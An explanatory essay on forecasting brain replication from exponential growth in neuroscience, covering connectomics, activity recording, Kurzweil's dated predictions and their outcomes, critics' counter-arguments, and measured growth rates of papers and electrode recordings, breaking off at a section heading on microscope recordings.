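# Exponential growth in neuroscience and whether a brain can be replicated within decades

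## What does it take to replicate a brain, and how does growing knowledge enter the forecast?

Neuroscience produces more papers, larger recordings and more detailed brain maps every decade. Some forecasters extrapolate this growth and conclude that within decades people will know enough to replicate a human brain, meaning to reproduce what it does by artificial means. The best known of these forecasters is the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. Other researchers expect replication much later, or never. They disagree partly about biology, but much of the disagreement arises because people mean different things by "replicate" or put different numbers into the same short formula.

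### The parts of a brain

A neuron is a cell specialised for signalling. It receives signals from other neurons through fine branches, and when the combined signal is strong enough, it fires a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about a millisecond and travels down the cell's output fibre. Most neurons in a human brain work this way, but in some small animals most neurons transmit smoothly varying voltages instead.

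A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes its signal to the next, usually by releasing a chemical across a gap 20 to 30 nanometres wide. Some synapses make the receiving cell more likely to fire, and others make it less likely. One neuron may have thousands of synapses.

Experience also strengthens some synapses and weakens others, and neurons grow new connections and prune old ones. These lasting changes, called plasticity, are the basis of learning, so a model with fixed connections can at best behave like a brain that has stopped learning.

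Neuromodulators, such as dopamine and serotonin, are chemicals that act more slowly and more widely than ordinary synaptic signals. They alter how whole groups of neurons respond, so the same wiring can produce different behaviour in a hungry animal and a fed one. A wiring map does not show them. Even a worm with about 300 neurons has more than 300 neuropeptides (small protein-like messengers, many of which act as neuromodulators), according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the whole field (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025).

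That worm is *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which is a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. A fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 (FlyWire, the project that mapped the brain of one female, lists 139,255). A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons and a human brain about 86 billion. The number of neurons increases nearly 500-fold from worm to fly, about 500-fold from fly to mouse, and about 1,200-fold from mouse to human.

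### Wiring comes from dead tissue, activity from living tissue

A modeller wants to know both how a brain's neurons connect and what they do. Researchers collect these two kinds of data with methods that are barely compatible.

To map the wiring, researchers chemically preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice. It sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or fuses two into one, and people correct these mistakes by hand, which is called proofreading. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (2025), Maximilian Schons estimates that proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a complicated mouse neuron. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. According to Januszewski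 and Jain in *A connectomics milestone* (2026), the largest connectome so far by number of neurons covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly, with more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections.

Neural activity can be measured only in a living animal, and there are two ways to do it. Electrodes pushed into the tissue record spikes with millisecond precision from up to a few thousand neurons. Alternatively, neurons can be engineered to carry a protein that glows when the cell is active, then filmed through a microscope. Filming has captured about a million neurons in a mouse, but typically at 1 to 30 frames a second, which is too slow to catch many individual spikes. Electrodes damage the tissue they pass through, and light does not reach deep into an opaque brain. As of autumn 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues could find no animal in which more than 90 per cent of the neurons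 had been recorded at once. The larval zebrafish came closest, at about 80 per cent, followed by the worm at roughly half. Schons gives about 1 per cent for the fruit fly and 1 to 2 per cent for the mouse, and the human figure rounds to zero.

Researchers have mapped the fly's entire brain but have recorded the activity of only about one in a hundred of its neurons. Mapping destroys the brain, so any recording has to come first. In practice, they map the wiring of one animal and record activity in others.

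A few projects have mapped the wiring and recorded the activity of neurons in the same animal. Francis Crick, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, wrote in 1979 that it was no use asking for "the exact wiring diagram for a cubic millimetre of brain tissue" together with the firing of all its neurons. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) achieved much of this in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*. An awake mouse, its head held still, watched film clips and moving patterns while the team imaged activity in its visual cortex in 14 scans over about a week. Colleagues at another institute then cut the same tissue into nearly 28,000 slices, which five electron microscopes photographed over about six months. The team could match the responses of some 75,000 neurons to a map with half a billion synapses. However, the block is only about 0.2 per cent of a mouse brain,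 proofreaders have corrected only some of its neurons, and the team recorded the 75,000 neurons in separate scans, never all at once.

The brain of a six-day-old zebrafish comes closest to having both its activity and its wiring recorded in full. Larval zebrafish are transparent, so a microscope can film neurons throughout the brain, and the brain is small enough to slice and map afterwards. *Fish Fire&Wire*, a collaboration between the Janelia Research Campus, Harvard and Google, combines activity and wiring for an animal with about 140,000 neurons. The project is unfinished, and the team estimates that the proofreading requires around 35 person-years.

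To replicate much bigger brains, modellers will have to pool data from many animals, which limits how closely a copy can match any one brain. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), expects the first emulations to be generic mouse or human brains, without any individual's memories and personality.

### Understanding a brain, copying it, or matching what it can do

Replicating a brain can mean explaining it, copying it, or building a machine with the same abilities. These goals require different knowledge, so each needs its own forecast.

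Understanding a brain means being able to explain how it produces behaviour and thought. Someone who understood a fly's brain could say why the fly turned left, and what it would have done if a certain group of cells had not fired. The 125 million connections in the male fly map are data for such an explanation, but someone still has to work out what they do.

Copying, or emulating, a brain means building a model that works the way the brain does. Zanichelli and colleagues take their definitions from a 2008 roadmap by the philosophers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A *simulation* matches the original's outputs when given the same inputs and starting conditions, but it can produce them by any internal means. An *emulation* also matches the outputs, but it does so by running the same internal causal processes as the original, at a chosen level of detail.

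Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It may pick up the writer's style and opinions well enough to fool a friend. If someone asks about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely invent something plausible, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A diary contains very little information compared with the brain that produced it. Many different inner states could have produced the same pages, so no amount of training on those pages can determine which one did. Any model fitted only to behaviour would have the same weakness, at least in situations unlike those in its training data.

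Schons calls large language models successful brain simulations in his 2025 guide, but writes in the 2026 essay that they are not brain simulators, because their architecture is so unlike a brain's. The definitions above fit the earlier usage because they set no requirements for what happens inside a simulation.

The definition of emulation depends heavily on the phrase "at a chosen level of detail". A modeller can treat each neuron as a point that adds up its inputs, treat it as a tree of compartments with their own voltages, or simulate single molecules. Schons requires what he calls a biologically faithful emulation to have a verified wiring diagram of every neuron, varied cell types including some that are not neurons, connections that grow and disappear, interacting neuromodulators, neurons with several compartments, timing to the millisecond, and a virtual body for the brain to control.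 No existing model has all of this, and no one knows whether the list is too long or too short. Zanichelli and colleagues say it is an empirical question which biological details an emulation needs, and they treat accuracy separately. A model can have everything on the list, and so count as an emulation, but still predict the real brain badly.

Reproducing a brain's abilities with a different design is the goal that depends least on neuroscience. An aeroplane flies with jet engines and a metal frame, without feathers or flapping muscles. Schons applies this comparison to language models, which finish sentences as people do but work differently from a brain. Someone who wants only the ability has to know a lot about the task but may need to know rather little about the brain.

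Schons quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, "What I cannot create, I do not understand", in support of the hope that people will come to understand brains by building them. Taken literally, the remark means that we must be able to create something to understand it, but it doesn't imply that creating it is enough. A perfect copy of a brain might be as puzzling as the original, though much easier to experiment on, since a researcher could stop it, alter one synapse and run it again.

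### From a growth rate to a date

The forecasting argument is short:

1. Knowledge of the brain grows exponentially, doubling every fixed number of years.
2. Some amount of knowledge, the threshold, is enough to replicate a brain.
3. Therefore knowledge will reach the threshold on a date that anyone can calculate.

The calculation takes one line of algebra. If people now hold an amount of knowledge *K* and it doubles every *D* years, then after *t* years they hold *K* × 2^(*t*/*D*). Setting this equal to the threshold and solving for *t* gives

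**years to threshold = doubling time × log2(knowledge needed / knowledge held)**

The logarithm to base 2 is the number of doublings still to go. If replication needs a thousand times what people now know, about ten doublings remain, because ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024. That would take about a century if knowledge doubles every ten years, or about thirty years if it doubles every three.

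Recording speed is a good test of the formula because it has a unit, measurements per second. Schons writes that in the 1980s researchers could sample perhaps five neurons 200 times a second, or 1,000 measurements a second. They can now sample a million neurons about 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements a second. This 20,000-fold gain in roughly 40 years is a little over 14 doublings, or one about every 2.8 years. Recording every neuron 200 times a second would take 14 billion measurements a second for a mouse and 17.2 trillion for a human. At the same doubling rate, that would take about 26 years for the mouse (9.5 doublings) and about 55 years for the human (19.7 doublings).

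Those dates are sensitive to rounding. Schons rounds today's rate down to a million measurements a second, so he describes the gain since the 1980s as a thousandfold. With his rounded figures, the doubling time becomes four years and today's rate is further from the threshold, so the forecast lengthens to 55 years for the mouse and 96 for the human.

The outlook in his guide is even worse for human brains, with recordings on that scale centuries away, "if not impossible". Both calculations give a shorter time. The most likely reason for the difference is physical limits, which Zanichelli and colleagues warn may cap the number of neurons anyone can record at once. The formula does not include such a cap, because it assumes that the doubling continues at the same pace until the threshold is reached.

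Even where that assumption holds, a forecaster has to choose what to count and estimate how fast it doubles and how far off the threshold is, all of which are uncertain.

The choice of what to count comes first because the other two choices depend on it. Papers, recorded neurons and mapped neurons can all be counted, and each count grows at its own rate. Understanding has no agreed unit, so anyone projecting it has to count something else and assume that understanding grows at the same rate. If a copy needs several kinds of knowledge, the date depends on whichever takes longest to acquire. A rapid fall in the price of wiring maps would not bring an emulation sooner if activity data were still missing. Schons hopes, however, that software will learn to infer a neuron's activity from its structure and molecules. If it does, nobody will have to record every neuron, and the worked example uses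 the wrong threshold.

The doubling time multiplies everything else in the formula, so an error in it changes the predicted wait by the same proportion. For the human recording target, a doubling time of seven years instead of 2.8 would increase the wait from 55 years to 138.

An error in the threshold does less harm, which is the method's main strength. Setting the threshold a thousand times too low makes the forecast wrong by only ten doublings, or 28 years at 2.8 years per doubling. A forecaster can therefore know very little about how much detail a brain copy needs and still give a date within a working lifetime. Opinions about that detail vary widely. In Schons's figures, a simple model neuron may have 100 adjustable numbers and a detailed one 50,000, but this 500-fold difference is only nine doublings. The error matters much more if growth is slow, since nine doublings take 90 years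 at ten years per doubling.

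## How have forecasters turned growth rates into dates?

The best-known forecast, in Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), uses a doubling time of about one year. At that rate, a quantity grows about a millionfold in 20 years, so even a distant threshold would be reached soon. Kurzweil therefore expected people to understand every region of the human brain in detail by about 2025 and to copy individual brains by the end of the 2030s. Other writers have used slower rates or linear growth and calculated waits of up to two centuries.

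### Kurzweil's argument of 2005

Kurzweil began by plotting the resolution of machines that image the brain from outside the skull. He found that resolution by volume doubled about every twelve months, so each year a scanner could divide the same piece of tissue into twice as many points. Scanning speed and cost were improving at comparable rates. He wrote that databases of brain scans and brain models were also doubling in size about once a year.

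Kurzweil next argued that models follow soon after data. By his count, researchers already had impressive models of a couple of dozen brain regions out of several hundred. One of these regions was the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form lasting memories. Ted Berger's group at the University of Southern California sent electrical signals into slices of rat hippocampus millions of times, recorded the output each input produced, fitted equations to the results and programmed the equations onto a chip. The group planned to disable an animal's hippocampus and test whether the chip could restore its memory. Kurzweil reasoned that if researchers could build such models with crude tools, they could model the remaining regions with better ones.

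Kurzweil also set a low threshold for reverse-engineering a brain region, which means working out its principles of operation. Researchers would need to scan only enough of its wiring to find the basic pattern. A region with billions of neurons has a limited number of neuron types, and he thought a whole region often behaves more simply than the neurons inside it. Copying a particular person's brain, which he called uploading, would require reproducing the details of each neuron and connection. He estimated that an upload needs about 10^19 calculations a second, compared with about 10^16 for matching human intelligence.

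No scanner outside the skull would capture those details, so for uploading Kurzweil relied on nanobots, robots the size of a blood cell or smaller. Billions of them would travel through the brain's capillaries, scan the neurons from close up and send out the data wirelessly. Almost every neuron lies within two or three cell-widths of a capillary, but the nanobots would have to get past the blood-brain barrier, the tightly packed cells that line the brain's blood vessels and keep most substances out. Kurzweil listed several ways to do this. For instance, a nanobot could stay in the bloodstream and push a very thin arm through the vessel wall, or break through the wall and repair the hole behind it. He expected the technology to be ready in the 2020s.

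From these trends, Kurzweil predicted that a computer model of human intelligence would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges questioning it by text could not tell it from a person. He expected computers, memory and nanobots to be good enough for uploading by the early 2030s. He then added several years for refinement and called the end of the 2030s a conservative date for the first successful upload. He put the model before the upload because he thought that copying a brain without understanding it was "unlikely to work", since nobody would know which molecular details to record.

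This timetable allowed for much slower growth than a yearly doubling. If researchers had modelled 24 of 300 regions by 2005, covering them all would have required a 12.5-fold increase, which is fewer than four doublings. Kurzweil allowed 20 years, so his forecast could have come true even if each doubling had taken more than five years. He therefore had some reason to complain about colleagues who expected a century of work, since he thought they were assuming that the current pace would stay constant.

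The calculation wrongly treats all brain regions as equally hard to model. Researchers tend to begin with the parts they can model. Kurzweil himself said that the part they understood least was the cerebral cortex, which handles perception, planning and most conscious thought.

### The forecasts that have come due

Several of his dates have now passed, and his record is much better for computers than for brains.

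| Kurzweil's forecast of 2005 | Due | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A supercomputer that makes 10^16 calculations a second | 2010 | Arrived in 2011 |
| The same speed in a machine the size of a personal computer | 2020 | Missed |
| Detailed understanding of how all brain regions work | 2025 | Missed |
| Effective software models of human intelligence | Mid-2020s | Arrived for many abilities, by a different route |
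| Nanobots that scan the brain from inside | 2020s | Not yet invented |

Japan's K computer passed 10^16 calculations a second in November 2011, about a year later than forecast. The fastest consumer graphics cards of 2020 fell well short of that speed, though the size of the gap depends on the numerical precision used. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil puts the speed of a 2023 Google cloud system at 2.6 × 10^19 operations a second, which is more than he thought an upload would need. If his estimates were right and computing speed were the only obstacle, uploading would already be possible.

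Kurzweil's forecast about software can count as a success if "models of human intelligence" means software with human abilities, since language models can write essays and pass bar exams. It can also count as a failure, because he expected such software to come largely from reverse-engineering the brain, and it came instead from training networks of very simple artificial neurons on huge amounts of data.

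His forecast about understanding the brain failed. The largest connectome is still that of a fruit fly, and no one has recorded more than a tiny fraction of a human brain's neurons at once.

The scanning trend did not last either. In 2005 the most common research scanner was functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity and could distinguish points one to three millimetres wide. Even the best research scanners today only distinguish points a fraction of a millimetre wide, so researchers still cannot watch single neurons in a living person without surgery. If the number of points in the same tissue had doubled every year for the 21 years since 2005, there would now be about two million times as many. Each would be 128 times narrower, or 8 to 23 micrometres across, about the width of a neuron's cell body.

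Recording from inside the brain has also improved more slowly than Kurzweil's rate. Schons's figures imply a doubling time of about 2.8 years. At that rate, the gain over 20 years would be about 140-fold instead of a millionfold.

Only three years remain for nanobots to be developed before the decade ends. *We Are the Borg*, The American Scholar's review of Kurzweil's 2024 book, describes his method of using nanobots to place electrodes in the brain as "yet-to-be-invented".

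Kurzweil probably never gave the even earlier date of 2020, though critics sometimes hold him to it. After Kurzweil spoke at a conference in August 2010, Ganapati's *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020* reported in Wired that reverse-engineering the brain might be only a decade away. Another copy of the story, Wired's *Reverse engineering of human brain* (2010), has 2030 and "two decades away". The later date fits his book, and Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) also gives 2030 as his earlier prediction, so 2020 looks like a reporter's mistake. In an interview that Computerwoche carried, Kurzweil said he expected a "very accurate detailed simulation" of all brain regions by the late 2020s. That deadline has not quite arrived, but the state of human brain mapping makes it very unlikely that anyone will meet it.

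### What Kurzweil kept and what he moved

In his 2024 book, Kurzweil keeps his dates of 2029 for the Turing test and 2045 for what he calls the Singularity, when people will have merged with AI and multiplied their intelligence millions of times. "So we have kept on schedule," he writes. Nautilus' review, *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia*, also finds that his expectations have barely changed in 20 years.

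The dates that depend on access to the brain did change. According to *New Book*, a review on a City University of New York blog, Kurzweil now expects nanobots in our capillaries in the 2030s and whole-brain uploads by the early 2040s. The nanobot date is about a decade later than before, and the upload date only a few years later. Uploading was some 34 years away in 2005 and, by the new date, less than 20 years away in 2024, so the wait is getting shorter rather than staying at 30 years. However, the new schedule leaves less time between the first usable nanobots and the first copied brain.

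Kurzweil's reasons have changed more than his dates. In 2005 he expected brain scans to supply much of the design for human-level AI. In his newer account, AI reaches human level through deep learning and then helps engineers connect computers to the brain. The progress he lists in the introduction is in AI, computing and genome sequencing, along with early links between brains and computers. Opinion on AI has moved towards his view. In a 2018 survey, AI experts put human-level machine intelligence at about 2060, and by May 2022 the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus had reached his date of 2029. None of this is evidence that knowledge of the brain has advanced as fast as he predicted in 2005.

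Even computing, his best case, grew more slowly than he had projected. In 2005 he wrote that the power of information technologies was doubling about every year and that the rate itself would rise. He now reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did then, and gives a doubling time of about sixteen months. Yearly doubling over the same 18 years or so would have produced a gain of about 260,000-fold, more than 20 times the actual gain. With a sixteen-month doubling time, reaching any threshold takes a third longer than with yearly doubling, so 20 years becomes about 27.

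### Sejnowski's forecast without a date

Terrence Sejnowski, a computational neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, made the argument more carefully in Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* (2010). He too saw two trends converging. Researchers were mapping the wiring of bigger brains, recording from more neurons at once and learning to switch chosen neurons on and off, while the speed and memory of computers grew exponentially. He wrote that if Moore's law, the long-running trend towards more powerful chips, did not break down first, computers would "at some point" be powerful enough and knowledge of the brain complete enough.

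By "complete", he meant complete enough to build devices that use the brain's principles. His examples were cars that share information about road conditions and power grids that sense and adjust their own load. He did not think building a human brain was necessarily desirable, "since we already have fully functional cats and humans".

Sejnowski's forecast is hard to refute because it has no date, but he did say what it depends on. During his lifetime, the clock speed of computers, the number of steps a processor takes each second, rose exponentially from thousands to billions and then levelled off. Computing power kept growing because engineers put more processors into each machine and learned to divide problems among them. This supports Kurzweil's view that a new technology can take over when an old one reaches its limit. But someone has to find the new technology, and past growth doesn't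 guarantee that this will happen in time.

Sejnowski's article also contains two forecasts with dates. Dharmendra Modha of IBM, who had just announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's brain, predicted that the largest supercomputer would simulate the basic elements of a human brain in real time by 2019. The neuroscientist Henry Markram had said in 2009 that he could build a human brain in ten years. Modha had the easier forecasting problem because he could count the neurons and synapses in his model, work out how much computing they required, and extend the trend in supercomputer power until it reached that amount, without having to quantify knowledge. Sejnowski doubted that reaching it would achieve much, and wrote that such a simulation would at best resemble the brain of a baby, or perhaps of someone psychotic.

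### Yearly doubling as an argument against Kurzweil

A critic of Kurzweil borrowed the premise of yearly doubling in 2015 and drew the opposite conclusion from it. If knowledge of neuroscience doubles every year, then going back from 2015 to 2005 means halving it ten times:

**(1/2)^10 = 1/1,024 ≈ 0.098 per cent**

By this reckoning, Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power with about a thousandth of the knowledge available ten years later. The critic cited recent findings that single neurons do more computing than Kurzweil had allowed for, gave a much higher estimate of that power, and thought a technological singularity unlikely this century.

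The critic did not say what had been counted or where the doubling time came from, and admitted that the figure was "a bit off" because knowledge was doubling only about every two years in 2005. If the doubling time had stayed at two years, knowledge would have doubled five times over the decade, and researchers in 2005 would have had about 3 per cent of the knowledge of 2015. If the pace had risen evenly from half a doubling a year to one, they would have had about 0.55 per cent.

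The premise undermines the critic's own estimate just as much. If knowledge doubles every year, it grows 2,048-fold in eleven years, so an estimate from 2015 would now rest on less than 0.05 per cent of what people know. An estimate made today would be equally out of date by 2037. Anyone who accepts the premise has to distrust every estimate of the brain's complexity, high or low, including the critic's replacement for Kurzweil's.

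Even if Kurzweil set his threshold a thousand times too low, yearly doubling would make up the difference in ten years. If the shortfall is in computing power, which doubles every 16 months, it would take about 13 years. A critic who puts the date after 2100 has to argue for slower growth, an enormously higher threshold, or a limit that stops the growth altogether.

### Slower growth, and growth in a straight line

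The psychologist Tal Yarkoni worked the sum backwards in *If we already understood the brain, would we even know it?* (2018). He assumed that people know 0.1 per cent of everything there is to know about the brain, gave them 200 years to learn the rest, and asked how fast knowledge would have to grow. A thousandfold gain over 200 years requires

**1,000^(1/200) − 1 ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 per cent a year**

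which corresponds to a doubling time of about 20 years. Yarkoni found this rate easy to believe, since the stock market has historically returned 6 to 10 per cent a year and he would like to think that neuroscience does better. At 6 per cent the same gain takes about 119 years, and at 10 per cent about 72.

The example shows that a low growth rate can close a large gap over a long period. Yarkoni picked both the gap and the deadline for the sake of argument, so the 3.5 per cent figure is not an estimate of how fast knowledge of the brain is growing. He also set a stricter target than replicating a brain would require, since he asked when neuroscientists would have nothing left to discover. Even then, he doubted that any one neuroscientist would feel they understood the brain, because no single person could absorb everything the field had learned.

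Some researchers reject exponential growth. The neurobiologist David Linden objected to Kurzweil that understanding of biology advances linearly. The economist Robin Hanson replied on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that anyone who says this must have at least a rough idea of how much of the work is done and how fast it is progressing, and he asked Linden for numbers. As an example, he supposed that 20 per cent of the work was done and each decade added another 5 per cent. The remaining 80 per cent would then take 160 years. Hanson did not offer these numbers as his own estimate, though he agreed that Kurzweil seemed too optimistic. He thought even a date a century away was worth publishing, so that people could start to prepare.

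In his example, knowledge goes from 20 to 25 per cent in a decade, which is growth of a quarter. If it kept growing by a quarter every decade, it would reach 100 per cent in about 72 years. So two people who agree on what is known today and on how much the next decade will add can still disagree by almost 90 years about when knowledge will be complete, because one expects it to grow by a constant amount each decade and the other by a constant percentage.

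With Yarkoni's numbers, growth of 3.5 per cent a year closes a thousandfold gap in 200 years, while adding the first year's amount every year would take about 28,000 years. The shape of the curve matters most to those who think we know very little now, because someone who believes that a thousandth of the work is done can expect a result only if growth is exponential, whereas someone who puts it at a fifth can expect one either way.

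### How far each assumption moves the date

For exponential growth, the formula gives the following waits. The one-year doubling time is Kurzweil's, and the 20-year one comes from Yarkoni's example. Doubling times of seven and 12 years roughly match the 10 and 6 per cent stock market returns that Yarkoni quotes.

| Knowledge needed, compared with knowledge now | Doublings | Doubling time 1 year | 7 years | 12 years | 20 years |
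|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 | 3 years | 23 years | 40 years | 66 years |
| 1,000 times | 10.0 | 10 years | 70 years | 120 years | 199 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 19.9 | 20 years | 140 years | 239 years | 399 years |

A doubling time 20 times longer makes the wait 20 times longer, but a gap 100,000 times larger makes the wait only six times longer. A prediction that a brain can be replicated "within decades" therefore depends mostly on the assumed doubling time. A replicated brain is at most 20 years away in every row if knowledge doubles every year, but closing even a tenfold gap takes most of a lifetime if it doubles every 20 years.

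The table assumes that the doubling time never changes, and a forecast can be vague about the threshold only if that holds. Suppose instead that the first doubling takes one year and each later one takes 20 per cent longer than the one before, as easy discoveries run out. A thousandfold gap then takes 26 years to close instead of 10, which is still within decades, but a millionfold gap takes 187 years instead of 20. If a forecaster sets the threshold a thousand times too low, and so mistakes a millionfold gap for a thousandfold one, the predicted date is off by about 160 years, compared with ten under steady growth.

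It also assumes that the threshold stays fixed, which Gerald Loeb, a biomedical engineer at the University of Southern California, disputes. In *Why we needn't fear the "singularity"*, Loeb (2015) compares brain science with astronomy. While engineers progressed from propeller planes to rockets that could leave the solar system, astronomers discovered that the universe contains billions of galaxies, so the edge of the known universe receded faster than anyone could approach it. Similarly, he argues, engineers can now pack nearly as many transistors onto a chip as the brain has neurons, but neuroscientists have learned that a neuron does far more than a transistor. He expects that by the time someone builds an electronic neuron that matches current knowledge, researchers will be asking about details that nobody has yet observed.

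Loeb's objection fits into the formula. If knowledge doubles every *D* years while the threshold itself doubles every *M* years, the wait becomes

**years to threshold = log2(knowledge needed / knowledge held) ÷ (1/*D* − 1/*M*)**

If knowledge must grow a thousandfold to reach a fixed threshold, and it doubles every seven years, the threshold is 70 years away. If the threshold itself doubles every 14 years, the wait increases to 140 years, and if it doubles every eight years, to about 560. If it doubles as fast as knowledge does, knowledge never reaches it. Rapid growth in discoveries therefore doesn't necessarily mean an early date, since the same discoveries may reveal how much more there is to copy.

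In his 2005 book, Kurzweil described a project that was scanning a mouse's nervous system at a resolution finer than 200 nanometres, and wrote that this was approaching the resolution needed for full reverse engineering. Researchers who map synapses today use slices several times thinner than that.

But discoveries can also lower the threshold, because neuroscientists may find that some feature of neurons makes no difference to what the brain does, and modellers can then leave it out. Kurzweil expected many such findings because he thought that much of the brain's fine detail is random and that each region follows a fairly simple plan. Loeb expected most of the new detail to matter.

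## How fast is brain science growing, by what can be counted?

The number of brain papers published each year has doubled about every 12 years. The number of neurons that researchers can record at once with electrodes doubles every four to seven years. The number they can film grew faster until about 2021, then levelled off. Wiring maps have grown in a few big jumps. None of these comes close to Kurzweil's doubling every year.

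### Papers

A count of brain papers depends on which papers are considered to be about the brain. For *Worldwide Trends in Brain Research*, Simard, Kozlowski and colleagues (2023) started with 794 keywords from papers funded by Brain Canada, a research foundation. Words such as "expression" and "activation" brought in too many papers from other fields, so the team checked samples by hand and cut the list to 247. They then searched the Web of Science, an index of the more heavily cited journals, and added everything in 513 journals devoted to the brain. They found 2,467,708 papers from 1991 to 2020, or 7 per cent of the whole index.

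Over those years the yearly total for all subjects rose from about 600,000 papers to more than 2 million. The brain's share rose from 5 to 7 per cent in the 1990s and to almost 8 per cent in the following decade, and has stayed there. Simard and colleagues give no doubling time, but one follows from their figures. Five per cent of 600,000 is 30,000 papers a year, and 8 per cent of 2 million is 160,000, so

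**doubling time = 29 years ÷ log2(160,000 / 30,000) ≈ 12 years**

These figures are rounded, but they fit the total. Steady growth from 30,000 to 160,000 papers a year would have produced about 2.35 million over the period, only 5 per cent fewer than the team found.

The number of brain papers will probably take longer than 12 years to double in the future. Part of the past growth came from brain research making up a rising share of science, and that share has stopped rising. If it stays flat, brain papers can grow only as fast as papers in general, which doubled about every 17 years in the same index.

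Much of the rest came from new researchers. China produced less than 1 per cent of brain papers around 2000 and 17 per cent in 2020, while the share of the United States fell from 47 per cent in 1991 to 34 per cent. Individual scientists don't seem to have become more productive. Fanelli and Larivière followed more than 40,000 of them in a 2016 study and found that, after adjusting for the growing number of co-authors, papers per scientist had not increased in a century. So the number of papers grows mainly because more people do research, and the number of researchers cannot keep growing at the same rate forever.

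Derek de Solla Price, who pioneered the measurement of science in the mid-twentieth century, argued that science grows exponentially because the more of it there is, the faster it grows. He also expected the curve to flatten eventually into an S as people and money ran short. In *Growth rates of modern science*, Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020) tested both ideas on four databases, the oldest of which goes back to the seventeenth century. The total number of papers ever published had doubled every 17.3 years on average, and an exponential fitted that total better than an S-curve. Growth could still level off as Price expected, because an S-curve looks like an exponential until it gets near the top.

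The number of papers doubled every 12.6 years between 1815 and 1881, every 18.7 years from then until 1952, and every 14 years since. The slower middle period included two world wars and two depressions. In the life sciences, the number has doubled every 14.8 years since 1945. Bornmann and colleagues count all the papers published up to a given year, whereas the 12-year figure for the brain is based on yearly output, but both measures double at the same rate under steady exponential growth.

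Counting cited works gives a much faster rate. In an earlier study with the same main title, Bornmann and Mutz (2014) took the works that recent papers cite and sorted them by year of publication. In one of their series, the number of cited works doubled every 7.8 years from about 1929 to 2002. When they simply counted papers in the Web of Science from 1980 to 2012, the number grew by 2.96 per cent a year, or a doubling every 24 years. Scientists cite recent work more than old work, and papers that are no longer cited aren't counted, so the citation method probably understates how much was published in the past. A forecaster could use either rate, but a thousandfold increase in papers takes 78 years at the faster one and about 240 at the slower.

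Neither rate is close to yearly doubling. If the number of brain papers published each year had doubled annually since 1991, it would have grown from 30,000 to 16 trillion by 2020, or about 2,000 for every person alive. Kurzweil never claimed that papers double every year, and the critic who in 2015 applied yearly doubling to neuroscience knowledge as a whole cannot have based that rate on paper counts.

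### Papers written with AI

Scientists have always been able to inflate the number of papers by dividing one result among several. AI now lets them write each paper faster. On 1 October 2026 arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, limited every submitter to two new papers a month as a stopgap while it improves its moderation. Boboris (2026) explains in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that AI tools have put in doubt the old practical limit on how fast anyone could produce papers.

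The server received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The first doubling took nearly eight years and the second took two. Most of these papers are in physics, mathematics and computer science, so the counts don't measure the growth of neuroscience, but neuroscientists have the same tools. Monthly submissions would grow a thousandfold in about 75 years at the earlier rate and in about 20 at the later one. Submissions have been doubling nearly four times as fast since 2024, but nobody has shown that people are learning that much faster.

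They may be learning somewhat faster, though. Avasthi (2026), a biologist who opposes the cap, points out that AI also speeds up research. With automated laboratories and software agents that run analyses overnight, a scientist can get from a question to a result in days instead of months. Some of the extra papers would then report extra science, and the cap would hide it by limiting the record to what volunteer moderators have time to handle.

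Whoever is right, the number of papers now depends partly on writing tools and on the rules meant to limit them. The figures from Simard and colleagues end in 2020, so this problem doesn't affect them. Any doubling time calculated from the papers of 2025 and 2026 will need much more explanation.

### Neurons recorded with electrodes

The number of neurons recorded at once is harder to inflate than the number of papers. The standard estimate of its growth comes from a 2011 *Nature Neuroscience* paper by Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording. According to *Revisiting the Moore’s law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*, they collected 56 studies spanning about five decades and plotted the largest number of neurons that anyone had recorded at once. The points lay close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means that growth was roughly exponential, with a doubling time of 7.4 years, give or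 take 0.4.

Stevenson and Kording expected researchers to record about 1,000 neurons at once within 15 years, and they were right. The main reason was the Neuropixels probe, a silicon needle thinner than a hair with about 960 recording sites. Several probes of a newer version, used together, have about 10,000. Researchers now routinely record from hundreds or thousands of neurons at once.

The growth may have sped up. Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording*, which keeps the list of electrode records up to date, still gives a doubling time of about seven years, though Stevenson has also published an estimate of six. Urai, Doiron and colleagues (2021) released an extended version of the data with *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior*, and a computational neuroscientist used it to test for acceleration. The usual method fits a straight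 line to the logarithms of the counts and gives every study equal weight. He used a method for count data that gives more weight to the large recent recordings, and the doubling time fell to 4.5 years. A curve with a shrinking doubling time fitted better still and gave a current doubling time of 3.6 years. Stevenson then tried slightly different models and got between 4.5 and 5.6 years.

Independent data support the middle of that range. Electrode recordings grew from a few hundred neurons in 2008 to several thousand in 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. If that is roughly a tenfold increase in 17 years, the number doubled about every five years.

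### Neurons recorded with microscopes

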